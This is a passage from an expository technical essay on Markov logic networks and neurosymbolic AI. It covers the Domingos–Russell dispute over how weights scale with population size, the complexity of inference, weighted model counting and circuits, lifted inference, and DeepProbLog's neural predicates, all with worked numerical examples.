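The comparison with naive Bayes and the Bayesian network is less fair because neither had access to the volunteers' rules, and much of Markov logic's advantage may have come from the volunteers' knowledge. CLAUDIEN's rules did badly on their own and lowered the score when the researchers added them to the volunteers' rules. In another test, the researchers combined the volunteers' rules with versions that CLAUDIEN had modified. Logic alone then scored 0.084, its best result, while Markov logic scored only 0.011,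 so learned weights don't improve every collection of formulas. The study also covered only one department and was conducted by the method's inventors.

### What Markov logic expresses badly

Some statements are awkward to write in first-order logic, and therefore in Markov logic. Domingos and Lowd give the example "every person has at least five friends". First-order logic has quantifiers for "all" and "at least one" but none for "at least five", so the user has to state that every person has five friends and then add ten conditions to ensure that no two of those friends are the same person. For someone with 100 acquaintances, the program must consider 75,287,520 possible groups of five. Giving the formula a weight doesn't help much, because a person with four friends violates it exactly as much as a person with none.

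This lack of partial credit is more general. *Recursive Random Fields* points out that Markov logic softens only the top level of a knowledge base, meaning the "and" that joins the formulas and any "for every" at the start of each one. The rest of each formula remains strictly logical. The formula "everyone at the party smokes" gets partial credit for each smoker, so a party with 99 smokers out of 100 nearly satisfies it, but "someone at the party smokes" gets the same credit for one smoker as for 99. A single weighted formula that joins three conditions with "and" is just as false when one condition fails as when all three do.

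The paper's solution is to let each feature be a Markov logic network, which can contain further networks. This makes some distributions exponentially shorter to write. It also makes the model more like a multilayer neural network, so its weights are harder to read as rules.

### Alchemy, Tuffy and DeepDive

Domingos's group released its software as Alchemy, an open-source package. The University of Washington's *Alchemy* page lists uses including matching records, modelling social networks and extracting information from text. Alchemy was the closest thing to an implementation of the proposed layer, because the user supplied formulas and data and the software did the learning and inference. A second version added methods that treat interchangeable objects as a group, and a separate package, Alchemy Lite, gave fast, exact answers for a restricted form of the language.

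Slow implementations limited the use of Markov logic. Niu, Re and colleagues wrote in *Tuffy* that existing implementations could not handle large real-world datasets and that this was preventing widespread adoption. Part of the problem arose before inference began. On one classification task, Alchemy spent more than 96% of its time producing the groundings, which it did by working backwards from each formula, much like Prolog.

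Tuffy uses a relational database for grounding. For the rule about friends, the database can join its tables of friendships and smokers and return the relevant groundings as rows. Database engineers had spent decades making such queries fast. On a record-matching task, grounding took Alchemy more than seven hours and Tuffy less than two minutes. Tuffy thus owes much of its speed to SQL's success as an interface layer, the kind of success Domingos wanted to repeat in AI.

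Tuffy became the basis of DeepDive, a Stanford system with users outside Markov logic research. In *Extracting Databases from Dark Data with DeepDive*, Zhang, Shin and colleagues describe how it turns text, tables and images from sources such as scientific papers and classified ads into database entries. A user might write a rule that two people are probably married if the words "and his wife" appear between their names. DeepDive would learn how reliable the rule is, combine it with other rules and assign a probability to each marriage it found.

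Members of the team founded a company, Lattice Data, to sell the technology. *Apple Just Acquired This Little-Known Artificial Intelligence Startup* (Rao, 2017) reported that Apple had confirmed buying the company but would not discuss its plans. According to Silicon UK, the price was reportedly about $200 million, and about 20 engineers were to join Apple. The sale suggests the technology was valuable, though Apple may have wanted the engineers more than the software. DeepDive's developers stopped active work on the public version that year. Their notice, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *DeepDive* page, directs readers to a newer project, Snorkel.

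Snorkel uses rules only to label training data. Users write the rules as short programs that guess an example's label, such as whether a sentence describes a marriage, and a statistical model estimates each program's reliability from how often the programs agree. Snorkel then uses the combined guesses to train an ordinary classifier, often a neural network. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Spin-Out Snorkel AI Solves a Major Data Problem* reports that in a project with Stanford Hospital, this approach took hours to label data that had taken people years of work. After training, the classifier answers queries without the rules or the statistical model.

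## Whether Markov logic survives a change in the number of objects

A Markov logic rule about houses doesn't name any particular house, so we can reuse a rule written for a village of ten houses in a town of a thousand. But the rule means the same in both places only if its weight carries over too. Russell argued in *Unifying Logic and Probability* that weights trained with one number of objects do not generalize to another, and that adding irrelevant objects can change a prediction "to an arbitrary extent".

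### One rule and n houses

A single rule is enough to show the problem: Alarm(h) ⇒ BurglarInTown, with weight 1. BurglarInTown is one ground atom for the whole town, and each of the n houses has an alarm. Suppose nobody has checked any of the alarms. To find the probability of a burglar, we compare two totals:

- If there is a burglar in town, the rule is true at every house, whether or not the alarm rings. Each house contributes e + e, so together they contribute (2e)ⁿ.
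- If there is no burglar, a house contributes e if its alarm is silent and 1 if it rings. Together they contribute (e + 1)ⁿ.

The probability is therefore

P(BurglarInTown) = 1 / (1 + ((e + 1)/(2e))ⁿ)

The fraction (e + 1)/(2e) is about 0.68. With no evidence, the probability of a burglar is 0.59 with one house and 0.98 with ten, and with a thousand houses it differs from 1 by about 10⁻¹⁶⁵. This happens because the rule can be violated only in a world without a burglar, where it can be violated at every house, so each additional unchecked house lowers the probability of no burglar.

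Richardson and Domingos recommend adding a formula for how common each thing is, but this only slows the effect. With a weight of −4.6 on Alarm(h), which makes alarms rare, the probability of a burglar is 0.52 for ten houses and 0.998 for a thousand. Adding a weight of −6.3 on BurglarInTown lowers the probability to 0.5 for a thousand houses, but also lowers it to 0.002 for ten houses.

The size of the town doesn't affect the probability of a burglar if somebody checks every alarm. When all the alarms are silent, each house contributes a factor of e whether or not there is a burglar, so the factors cancel and the probability is 0.5. If one alarm rings and the rest are silent, it is 0.73. But if Holmes has checked ten silent alarms and the model then gains ten houses he hasn't visited, his probability of a burglar rises from 0.5 to 0.98.

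### The exchange between Domingos and Russell

*Communications of the ACM*, which had published Russell's article, later printed a letter from Domingos, Kristian Kersting, Raymond Mooney and Jude Shavlik. They argued that Markov logic subsumes first-order Bayesian networks and so can't have a problem that those networks avoid. Russell's printed response addressed other parts of the letter, such as the speed of inference, but not this argument.

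Domingos and Lowd answered more specifically in 2019 that users can normalize the weights locally. In the burglar example, the original rule makes each alarm ring with probability 0.5 if there is a burglar and 0.27 if there isn't. We can replace it with four formulas, one for each combination of alarm and burglar, whose weights are the logarithms of 0.5, 0.5, 0.27 and 0.73. An unchecked house then contributes a factor of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 if there is a burglar and 0.27 + 0.73 = 1 if there isn't. The probability of a burglar therefore stays where the user set it, however many unchecked houses there are.

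This works, but the result is a Bayesian network in Markov logic notation, with an arrow from the burglar to each alarm. The user can no longer choose the weights freely, and introducing another weighted rule about alarms would generally stop the contributions from adding up to 1. This makes it harder to write rules separately and merge them, which was much of the appeal of Markov logic.

Markov logic subsumes Bayesian networks for any fixed, finite list of objects, but this is less certain when one set of formulas has to work for any number of objects. *Aggregation and Population Growth*, by Poole, Buchman and colleagues, proves that Markov logic needs a formula that relates several individuals at once to represent a model in which many independent events jointly influence another event. *Domain size asymptotics for Markov logic networks* (Koponen, 2025) proves that some Bayesian-network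 templates differ from every Markov logic network without quantifiers once there are enough objects. Conversely, Markov logic can make each person's chance of having flu depend on how many others have it, which the templates in her comparison can't do if flu is the only relation.

Domingos and Lowd also wrote that ordinary, globally normalized weights are quite robust in practice. One reason they gave is that factors from irrelevant objects cancel, though in the example this holds only for objects whose state is known. The other is that the number of relations per object varies much less than the number of objects. Someone in a city may have no more friends than someone in a village, and if the program knows who is friends with whom, the friendship rule is automatically true for everyone else and has no effect. This is a good defence for data with recorded relations, but it doesn't help when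 the program has to infer the relations, or when every house bears on one question.

Russell's contrast with Bayesian networks also needs qualifying. He says that open-universe models avoid the problem by modelling which objects exist separately from their properties, and by allowing for unobserved objects. But *Population Size Extrapolation in Relational Probabilistic Modelling*, by Poole, Buchman and colleagues, shows that probabilities in directed models can also change with the population. Often they should change. If each house has a burglary with probability 0.003, the chance of at least one burglary is 0.03 in a village of ten houses and 0.95 in a town of a thousand. The probability for any one house stays at 0.003 in this directed model because the user specified it, whereas in an ordinary Markov logic network it can change with the population too.

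Russell was therefore right about how Markov logic behaves by default, and Domingos and his colleagues were right that some Markov logic models do not have the problem. Users have to know which kind they have written, but they cannot tell from the logical form of the formulas.

### Small weights in large populations

The effect is stronger for rules that relate objects to one another. For example, a model might have only one formula, that friends have the same smoking habits, with weight 1.1, and no data on who is friends with whom. The probability that everyone or no one smokes is 0.69 with two people and 0.99 with ten. It rises because a lone smoker among ten people would differ from nine others, and each of those pairs lowers the score.

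Even a weight of 0.01 has this effect once there are enough people. With two people, it raises the probability that they match from 0.5 to only 0.502, but with a thousand, it raises the probability that everyone smokes or nobody does to 95%. Koponen proves a similar result for most single formulas. Under mild conditions, as the number of objects grows, any positive weight puts nearly all the probability on worlds that would have almost none if the weight were zero.

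Poole and colleagues found that when a formula links one atom to a whole population, as in the burglar example, the atom's probability often either does not depend on the population's size or tends to 0 or 1 as the population grows. They compared this with MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. The share of users aged between 25 and 45 might well vary with the number of films they have rated, but nobody would expect that number to determine a user's age with certainty. A model whose formulas mention only a user's age and the films they have rated must therefore be wrong for large numbers of films, whatever its weights.

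### Dividing the weights

If adding objects makes a rule too strong, its weight can be reduced to compensate. In *Domain-Size Aware Markov Logic Networks*, Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2019) divide each formula's weight by the largest number of groundings that any one of its atoms can take part in. BurglarInTown takes part in n groundings, so the weight becomes 1/n. With no evidence, the probability of a burglar is then 0.59 for one house and 0.62 for both ten and a thousand. Mittal and colleagues report significant gains over existing methods on three benchmarks.

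The table compares the three ways of handling the burglar rule. The locally normalized version starts from a probability of 0.5.

| Evidence | Houses | Ordinary weight | Divided weight | Locally normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarms checked | 10 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| No alarms checked | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| All silent | 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| All silent | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
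| One rings, the rest are silent | 10 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| One rings, the rest are silent | 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The probability of a burglar falls in all three versions when every alarm is silent, but it falls below 0.5 only in the locally normalized version. In that version, the probability is low even when one of the ten alarms rings, because an average of 27% of alarms ring without a burglar.

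The last two rows also show that dividing the weight changes what the rule means. One ringing alarm has the same effect in a town of any size under an ordinary weight, but a divided weight counts only the share of alarms that ring, so one alarm in a thousand has almost no effect. Training data may not show which is right. Poole and colleagues consider three hypotheses about when people are happy, which are that at least five of their friends are kind, that at least half of their friends are kind, or that no more than five of their friends are unkind. All three make the same predictions for people with ten friends, but for people with 20 friends they require at least 5, 10 and 15 kind friends respectively.

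Weitkämper (2025), in *Scaling the weight parameters in Markov logic networks*, therefore argues that the choice depends on the application. For example, divided weights suit a model trained on a random sample of a larger dataset, because a sample preserves proportions better than counts. He also shows that division corrects only some of the probabilities. In the burglar example, the probability that a particular alarm rings still tends to 0.5 as the town grows, whatever the rule's original weight. BurglarInTown appears in n groundings and each alarm in only one, so a divisor that suits BurglarInTown is far too large for an individual alarm.

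Weitkämper avoids this conflict by dividing the weights in a directed model, where each rule influences only one atom. The probabilities in large populations then depend on the weights, and he gives an algorithm for calculating them. However, his models can't contain cycles, so atoms can't influence each other mutually as they can in Markov logic. For Markov logic itself, Koponen knows of no rescaling that always keeps the weights relevant, but she shows that some networks don't need rescaling.

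### Models that ignore unseen objects

A stricter solution is to use only models whose answers can't change when someone adds objects. Jaeger and Schulte (2018), in *Inference, Learning, and Population Size*, call such a model projective. Its distribution for ten houses must equal its distribution for a thousand houses with the other 990 summed out. In their example, predictions about a Facebook group with 100 members shouldn't change because 1,000 strangers have joined Facebook.

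Projective models also take less computation to use. To answer a question about Anna and Bob, a program has to ground the model only for Anna, Bob and anyone mentioned in the evidence. It doesn't need to know how many other people there are. Projectivity also makes it easier to justify learning from part of a network, provided that the part is a random sample. But projectivity alone doesn't guarantee good estimates, and a sample collected by following links from person to person would still be misleading.

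Rescaling the weights can't make every Markov logic network projective. With one house, the burglar rule gives a probability of at most 2/3, however large its weight, so no weight can reproduce the 0.98 it gives with ten houses. Jaeger and Schulte prove that neither Markov logic nor relational Bayesian networks are projective in general.

Jaeger and Schulte show that a Markov logic model is projective if any two atoms in the same formula contain exactly the same variables. Alarm(h) ⇒ Burglary(h) and Smokes(x) ⇒ Cancer(x) meet this condition, so their weights carry over to a town of any size if all the other formulas meet it too. The rule about friends fails because Friends(x, y) contains a variable that Smokes(x) doesn't. If every formula meets the condition, Anna's smoking must be independent of her friendship with Bob. Jaeger and Schulte left open whether any practical domain fits this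 restriction naturally.

Some models, including the locally normalized burglar model, fail the test but are still projective. The same method works for friendship. Suppose each person smokes with probability 0.5, and any two people are then friends with probability 0.5 if their smoking habits match and 0.25 if they differ. People about whom nothing is known no longer affect the answer, but learning that two people are friends still raises the probability that their habits match from 0.5 to 0.67. According to *The generalised distribution semantics and projective families of distributions* (2022), Malhotra and Serafini showed that every projective Markov logic network with at most two variables per formula is of this general kind, called a relational block model.

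Rules about three objects are harder to keep in a projective model. Chen, Weitkämper and Malhotra (2024), in *Understanding Domain-Size Generalization in Markov Logic Networks*, cite an earlier theorem which implies that projective models of this type can't include features such as transitivity. This excludes a weighted formula for the tendency of a friend's friend to be a friend, and the transitivity formula that Markov logic relies on to match citations.

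Chen and colleagues therefore look for networks that are nearly projective but can still use any formula. They prove a limit on how much a network's predictions about a small group can change when the group becomes part of a larger population. The limit depends on the spread between the largest and smallest total weights the formulas can give a set of objects. If the spread is zero, additional objects have no effect. Dividing the weights reduces the spread, and so does regularization, a standard training method that penalizes large weights. On four datasets, methods that reduced the spread led to better predictions for larger populations. But a smaller spread also makes the formulas distinguish less sharply between likely and unlikely worlds, so a user who needs strong rules about relations may still have to relearn the weights when the population changes.

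## The cost of inference, and circuits as a response

Around 2006, Domingos thought graphical models fell short as an interface layer because they were not expressive enough. He proposed Markov logic as the remedy and listed faster first-order inference as a topic for future research. By 2025, he was giving a different reason, writing that graphical models were a common language for probabilistic AI but were "limited by the cost of inference", and that Markov logic had the same problem.

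This second diagnosis is harder to answer. Domingos had accepted from the start that a layer would reduce performance somewhat, but the computation needed for inference can double with each added variable.

### What the theorems rule out

In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. A method that was fast on every network could therefore be used to quickly solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, explains that the proof encodes one of these problems, satisfiability, as a network. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true.

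Suppose A, B and C are each independently true with probability 0.5, and a fourth variable is true exactly when the formula "(A or B) and (C or not A)" is true. Four of the eight assignments to A, B and C satisfy the formula, so the fourth variable is true with probability 4/8. Checking whether such a probability is above zero amounts to solving satisfiability, while computing it exactly amounts to counting the solutions. Counting is believed to be much harder than finding one solution. Exact inference is complete for #P, the complexity class of counting problems, which means it is as hard as any problem in that class.

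Approximate inference is also hard. A program that always outputs 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5, but Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that guaranteeing any smaller error is NP-hard. Suppose a program could always get within 0.49. We condition on the formula being true and use the program to estimate the probability of A. If the estimate is above 0.5, the actual probability can't be zero, so some solution has A true. Otherwise the actual probability can't be one, so some solution has A false. We fix A accordingly and repeat the process for B and the remaining variables, which gives a complete solution after one query per variable.

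Random sampling has the same limit unless randomized algorithms can solve satisfiability quickly, which experts doubt. In *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations*, Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2019) dispute the common belief that loosening the guarantee makes the problem easy.

Roth's result matters most for combining probability with logic. *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* (Roth, 1993) considers Horn formulas, the kind of if-then rule on which Prolog is built. A program can check whether a set of Horn rules is consistent in time proportional to the length of the set. But counting the worlds that satisfy the rules is intractable, and so is estimating the count for most of the restricted kinds of formula Roth studied. Attaching probabilities to easy rules can therefore make them hard to reason with.

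These are all worst-case results, and some large classes of network are easier. Dagum and Luby later found a fast randomized method for networks without extreme probabilities. Its guarantee requires a limit on how much a variable's parents can change the probability of any of its values. Holmes's alarm rings with a probability between 0.001 and 0.95, a ratio of 950. Logic is supposed to contribute strict rules, such as one that forbids the alarm to ring without a cause. That rule makes the smallest probability zero and the ratio infinite, so the guarantee no longer applies.

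### Chains and grids

The time inference takes also depends on the shape of the graph. Variable elimination is the general form of the calculation the neighbour used to work out whether H1 was empty. It removes one variable at a time by multiplying all the factors that include the variable and summing over its values, which leaves a new factor over the variable's neighbours. If the variable and its k neighbours can each be true or false, this step covers 2ᵏ⁺¹ combinations.

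The order can greatly affect the amount of computation. Suppose one earthquake variable is linked to 20 alarms. Removing the earthquake first creates a factor over all 20 alarms, with more than a million entries. If the program removes the alarms first, no step has more than four combinations.

A graph's treewidth is the largest number of neighbours that any variable has at its removal, under the best possible order. As Peyrard, Cros and colleagues (2015) explain in *Exact or approximate inference in graphical models*, a chain has treewidth 1, like any other tree, and the treewidth of a rectangular grid is the length of its shorter side. The cost of elimination grows in proportion to the number of variables but exponentially with the treewidth:

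| Graph | Variables | Treewidth | Combinations in the largest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1,000 | 1 | 4 |
| Grid, 10 × 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 2,048 |
| Grid, 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 32 | 8.6 billion |

A 500-by-500-pixel photograph, with each pixel linked to the ones beside it, has treewidth 500, which is far too large for exact elimination on any computer. Finding the best elimination order is NP-hard, but simple rules of thumb usually find a good one. On networks averaging several hundred variables, the rules that Peyrard and colleagues tested took less than 0.4 seconds.

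Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha (2012), in *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models*, prove that no other property of the graph can make inference easy when the treewidth is high, given a standard assumption about computation and a conjecture about graphs. *Polynomial Bounds for the Grid-Minor Theorem* (2013) has since proved the conjecture. However, the result concerns methods that have to work whatever numbers the factors contain, so inference in a high-treewidth network may still be easy if its factors have some special property.

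Relational rules routinely produce high treewidth. With 1,000 people there are a million Friends atoms, and the rule that a friend's friend is a friend has a billion groundings, because it ranges over three people at a time. The rule that friends have similar smoking habits has only a million groundings, but it links every person's smoking to everyone else's. The treewidth is then at least 999, and the largest step has at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰¹. Real collections of facts are often much bigger. Google's Knowledge Vault held 1.6 billion facts from the web, each with its own probability (Beame, Gribkoff and colleagues, 2014, *Symmetric Weighted First-Order Model Counting*).

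### Turning inference into counting

Many programs begin by translating the model into a logical formula with weights on its atoms. The weight of an assignment is the product of the weights of its atoms, and weighted model counting sums the weights of the assignments that satisfy the formula.

Suppose the only rule is that an alarm (A) means a burglary (B), with weight ln 3, so that a world that satisfies the rule is three times as probable as one that breaks it. Beame and colleagues describe a translation that adds a new atom R and replaces the rule with one strict formula, "R, or not A, or B". R has weight 1/2 if true and 1 if false, while A and B have weight 1 either way. In a world that satisfies the original rule, R can be true or false, which contributes 1/2 + 1 = 3/2. In the world that breaks it, R has to be true, which contributes 1/2, so the ratio is still three to one.

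The weights of all satisfying assignments add up to 5. Those with an alarm add up to 2, and those with both an alarm and a burglary add up to 1.5, so the probability of a burglary given an alarm is 1.5/2, or 0.75. Other queries work the same way. People who write counting programs don't need to know what the atoms mean, and any improvement they make speeds up inference in every translated model.

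### Compiling the count into a circuit

A counting program doesn't have to list the assignments. If the alarm is silent, the formula is true whatever B and R are. If the alarm rings, either there is a burglary and R is free, or there is no burglary and R must be true. Writing a for the weight of A when true and a′ for its weight when false, and similarly for the others, the total is

a′ × (b + b′) × (r + r′) + a × (b × (r + r′) + b′ × r)

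A circuit is an expression like this stored as a graph, so the program calculates shared parts such as r + r′ only once. This circuit needs nine additions and multiplications, compared with 20 for listing the seven satisfying assignments. It counts correctly because the two sides of a product never share an atom and no world belongs to both sides of a sum.

The same circuit answers different questions when its inputs change. Setting a′ to 0 removes the worlds with a silent alarm, and the circuit outputs 2. Setting b′ to 0 as well gives 1.5. The inputs can also come from a neural network. Since the circuit contains only sums and products, an automatic-differentiation library can pass an error in the answer back to the network, as joint training requires.

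Each query takes time proportional to the size of the circuit, which may be huge. Suppose that 20 guests need separate rooms in a 20-room hotel, and the program assigns rooms to one guest at a time. After ten guests, any of 184,756 sets of rooms may be taken, and each leaves a different problem for the rest of the circuit. With 40 guests and 40 rooms, there are about 138 billion possible sets at the halfway point. Marra and colleagues note that such exponential growth can make it difficult or impossible to compile a circuit, store it in memory and evaluate it repeatedly. If counting is as hard as experts believe, this growth must occur for some formulas, since small circuits that were quick to build would make counting easy. Compilation is therefore useful mainly when the circuit is manageable and many queries use it, as in training, where the program may evaluate one circuit on thousands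 of examples.

### Faster hardware and one more digit

Graphics processors make large circuits much faster to evaluate. DeepLog, a software framework for neurosymbolic systems, compiles logical formulas into circuits and arranges them so that many operations run at once. Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues (2025), in *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine*, timed it on a task in which a network reads handwritten digits and a logical program adds the numbers they form. They compared it with DeepProbLog, an older system that runs on an ordinary processor. Manhaeve, Colamonaco and colleagues (2026), in *DeepLog*, give these times in seconds per query, which include running the network:

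| Digits per number | DeepProbLog | DeepLog, ordinary processor | DeepLog, graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00614 | 0.0000109 | 0.00000056 |
| 2 | 0.0352 | 0.0000413 | 0.0000015 |
| 3 | 0.132 | 0.00243 | 0.00015 |
| 4 | no figure | 0.196 | 0.054 |

At three digits, DeepLog on a GPU is almost 900 times as fast as DeepProbLog. But adding a fourth digit makes DeepLog about 355 times slower, so a single extra digit uses up most of that gain. The GPU's speed advantage over a CPU also falls, from 16-fold at three digits to less than fourfold at four. If a fifth digit made each query another 100 times slower, a pass through 10,000 training examples would take about 15 hours.

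Addition doesn't require this growth. A person adding two numbers on paper works from right to left and has to remember only whether to carry a one. A program that did the same would consider at most 200 combinations per column (two carry values times 100 digit pairs), or 800 for four columns. The columns form a chain linked only by the carry, and the growth comes from a representation that doesn't exploit this. Better compilation could therefore save more time than better hardware, but only on problems that have this kind of structure.

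Current chips also suit neural networks better than symbolic operations. *CogSys* (Wan, Yang et al., 2025) profiled a system for solving visual puzzles and found that its symbolic part took 87% of the running time but performed only 19% of the arithmetic. The system manipulates symbols encoded as long vectors and doesn't use probabilistic circuits, so these figures may not apply to circuits. But they suggest that symbolic reasoning is slow partly because of hardware design.

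### Counting people in groups

Lifted inference avoids some of the growth by treating interchangeable objects together. Suppose the rule that friends have the same smoking habits has weight ln 3, and we know nothing about any of n people. Then only the number of people who smoke matters, not which ones.

For an ordered pair of people with the same habits, the rule is true whether or not the first considers the second a friend, so the pair contributes 3 + 3 = 6. If their habits differ, the pair contributes 3 without friendship and 1 with it, or 4 in total. Counting each person's pair with themselves, there are k² + (n − k)² pairs of the first kind and 2k(n − k) of the second. The partition function is therefore

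Z = sum over k from 0 to n of C(n, k) × 6^(k² + (n − k)²) × 4^(2k(n − k))

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose the k smokers. For 1,000 people, this replaces 2¹⁰⁰¹⁰⁰⁰ worlds with 1,001 terms. The graph's treewidth is still at least 999, but the calculation is easy because the factors are all copies of one rule.

Guy Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that something similar is possible for any fixed formula with at most two logical variables. If all the atoms of a relation have the same weight, the time grows only as a power of the number of objects. Beame and colleagues showed that this guarantee can't extend to every formula with three variables, unless a class of apparently hard counting problems turns out to be easy. They also found a fast method for one formula with four variables, so the number of variables alone doesn't determine whether a formula is hard. The rule about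 a friend's friend has three variables, so the two-variable guarantee doesn't cover it, but their result doesn't settle whether it is hard.

The guaranteed class has grown since then. *Weighted model counting beyond two-variable logic* (Kuusisto and Lutz, 2018) added statements such as "every house is in exactly one region". *Weighted First-Order Model Counting over Ordered Domains* (2026) studies ordered objects, such as houses along a street.

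Evidence about individuals can destroy the symmetry. Learning who smokes leaves most of it intact, because the program can group people as smokers, non-smokers or unknown and treat each group's members alike. In this example, the program can even handle a different probability of smoking for each person, by adding people one at a time and keeping a total for each possible number of smokers. But an irregular record of who is friends with whom may leave no two people interchangeable.

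Beame and colleagues illustrate the difference with the formula "for every x and y, R(x) or S(x, y) or T(y)". If each relation has one weight, the count for 1,000 objects is a sum of about a million terms. The problem becomes #P-hard if every atom can have its own weight. A neural network that judges whether two photographs show the same house produces a different score for each pair, so lifting may fail when a network supplies the evidence.

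### Restricting the language

Domingos's group also developed tractable Markov logic, a language in which every model can be queried efficiently. It describes objects by their classes and parts. Each division of a class into subclasses becomes a sum in the calculation of the partition function, and each division of an object into parts becomes a product, so inference takes time proportional to the size of the model.

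For example, suppose a house is detached with probability 0.4 and otherwise a flat, and that half of detached houses and 80% of flats have no alarm. The probability that a house has no alarm is the sum 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68. If a street has ten such houses, the probability that none has an alarm is the product 0.68¹⁰, or about 0.02.

This works well for things that divide neatly into parts, but friendships that cut across every grouping of people are much harder to represent. That limits its use as the language for nearly all of AI that Domingos had wanted.

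### Approximation and learned inference

Sampling doesn't restrict the language, but it works poorly with strong rules. Suppose the factor for the two flatmates' colds makes matching states e¹⁰ times as probable as different ones, instead of three times. A sampler that updates one person at a time, like the one in BUGS, may start with both of them ill. At each update, the chance that one recovers alone is about 1 in 22,000. For thousands of steps, the sampler will probably generate only worlds where both have colds, and so estimate the probability that both are ill at 1, when the correct value is 0.5.

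Domingos's group designed the MC-SAT sampler, which Alchemy and Tuffy use, to handle such rules. At each step, it randomly selects some of the formulas that are true in the current world and moves to another world that satisfies them all. Its theoretical guarantee relies on the assumption that all worlds satisfying the selected formulas are equally likely to be chosen. Beame and colleagues point out that the program used for this step in practice doesn't ensure this and has produced very inaccurate estimates in several known cases.

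Other methods bound the error. *Probabilistic Inference*, a textbook section, describes anytime algorithms that return a range containing the exact probability and narrow it as they run. Suppose a program has examined worlds with a total probability of 0.95, and a statement is true in examined worlds totalling 0.30. The statement's probability must then be between 0.30 and 0.35, however many worlds remain. That may be enough to decide whether to send a patrol, but the range can take a very long time to narrow when the probability is spread over many worlds.

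A-NeSI trains neural networks to do the inference. In the addition task, it is easy to generate random digits and add them, but hard to sum the probabilities of all the digit combinations that could have produced a given total. A network trained on these simulated additions can learn to estimate that sum of probabilities. Most of the computation then happens before the first real query, and each later answer is fast. Marra and colleagues stress the need to check the quality of such approximations for each task. A network trained on typical cases may do poorly on unusual ones, and its answers to different queries need not be consistent with a single joint distribution.

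### Hard in the worst case

Marra and colleagues accept that exact counting is #P-hard, but they reject the "blanket claim" that symbolic methods cannot scale. They note that solvers for logical formulas can handle problems with millions of variables, even though satisfiability is also hard in the worst case. These solvers look for one solution, which is often much easier than adding up all the solutions.

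Similar evidence exists for graphical models when the task is to find the most probable world. Peyrard and colleagues compared exact methods on 1,344 problems, mostly from computer vision, with a limit of one hour and four gigabytes of memory. Plain variable elimination ran out of memory on 83% of them. A method that combined the same analysis of the graph with a search used less than 1.7 gigabytes and solved more problems than either of the other two methods. Variable elimination and the combined method both take time exponential in the treewidth in the worst case, so one couldn't have predicted the difference from the theorem alone.

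The theorems therefore don't rule out any particular application. They are a bigger problem for a general interface layer, whose users are supposed to write models without studying the inference methods underneath. SQL queries can be slow too, but the time for a fixed query grows at most polynomially with the size of the database. A Markov logic user can start with a rule about friends that takes 1,001 terms to evaluate, then lose the guarantee of polynomial time by adding one line about friends of friends or loading a table of real friendships. This change isn't visible in the notation, so the user has to know about symmetry and treewidth to understand why the program has stopped responding.

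## Connecting a network's outputs to logical variables

A circuit can take its probabilities from a neural network, but only if each output corresponds to an atom in the rules. A vector of 1,000 numbers describing a street has no such correspondence built in. Somebody has to choose the atoms, attach a network to them and find a way to train it, usually without a label for every atom. One popular solution builds on a simpler type of probabilistic model than Markov logic.

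### Random facts and strict rules

In the distribution semantics, all uncertainty lies in a list of facts. Each fact is true with a given probability, independently of the others, and ordinary logical rules determine everything else. Taisuke Sato published the semantics in 1995, and David Poole had proposed a similar form in 1993. *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (Faronius and Dos Martires, 2025) traces the idea back to Laplace.

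ProbLog, a probabilistic version of Prolog, works this way. In *DeepProbLog* (2018), Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues illustrate it with another version of the burglar alarm, which has four random facts. A burglary has probability 0.1 and an earthquake 0.2, and Mary and John are able to hear the alarm with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4. The rules are that a burglary or an earthquake sets off the alarm, and anyone who hears the alarm calls.

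The truth values of the four facts determine everything else, so there are 16 possible worlds. The world with a burglary, no earthquake and only Mary in earshot has probability 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.024. The 16 probabilities add up to 1, so there is no partition function to compute. Mary calls in six worlds, three where John can hear and three where he can't, and their probabilities add up to 0.14.

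Conclusions drawn from independent facts can be dependent. John calls with probability 0.112, but this rises to 0.4 if Mary has called, because her call means the alarm is ringing.

The rules allow no exceptions, so the user has to express exceptions as further random facts. To reproduce Holmes's alarm, we can add one fact for each combination of burglary and earthquake, with probabilities 0.95, 0.94, 0.29 and 0.001. The alarm rings if the fact for the combination that occurs is true. The same method works for any Bayesian network whose variables have finitely many values.

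### Neural predicates

DeepProbLog extends ProbLog with neural predicates, whose probabilities come from a neural network instead of the user. For example, the predicate digit(image, value) can use a network that takes an image of a handwritten digit and returns ten probabilities that add up to 1. A two-line program can then add two such digits. One line links the predicate to the network, and the other defines the sum of two images as the sum of their digits.

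Suppose the network reads the first image as a 1 with probability 0.8 or a 7 with probability 0.2, and the second as a 2 with probability 0.6 or a 3 with probability 0.4. There are four possible worlds:

| First image | Second image | Probability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.48 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.32 | 4 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.12 | 9 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.08 | 10 |

The probability that the sum is 3 is therefore 0.48. If several worlds had the same sum, the program would add their probabilities.

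Manhaeve and colleagues describe neural predicates as "an interface between the logic and the neural side". This is close to an interface layer in Domingos's sense, because each side only has to support one operation. The network returns probabilities, and the logic returns the derivative of the answer with respect to each of them. A programmer can replace either the digit reader or the rules without changing the other. The software only ensures that the probabilities add up to 1, and it can't ensure that digits given a probability of 0.8 are correct 80% of the time.

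### Learning to read digits from their sums

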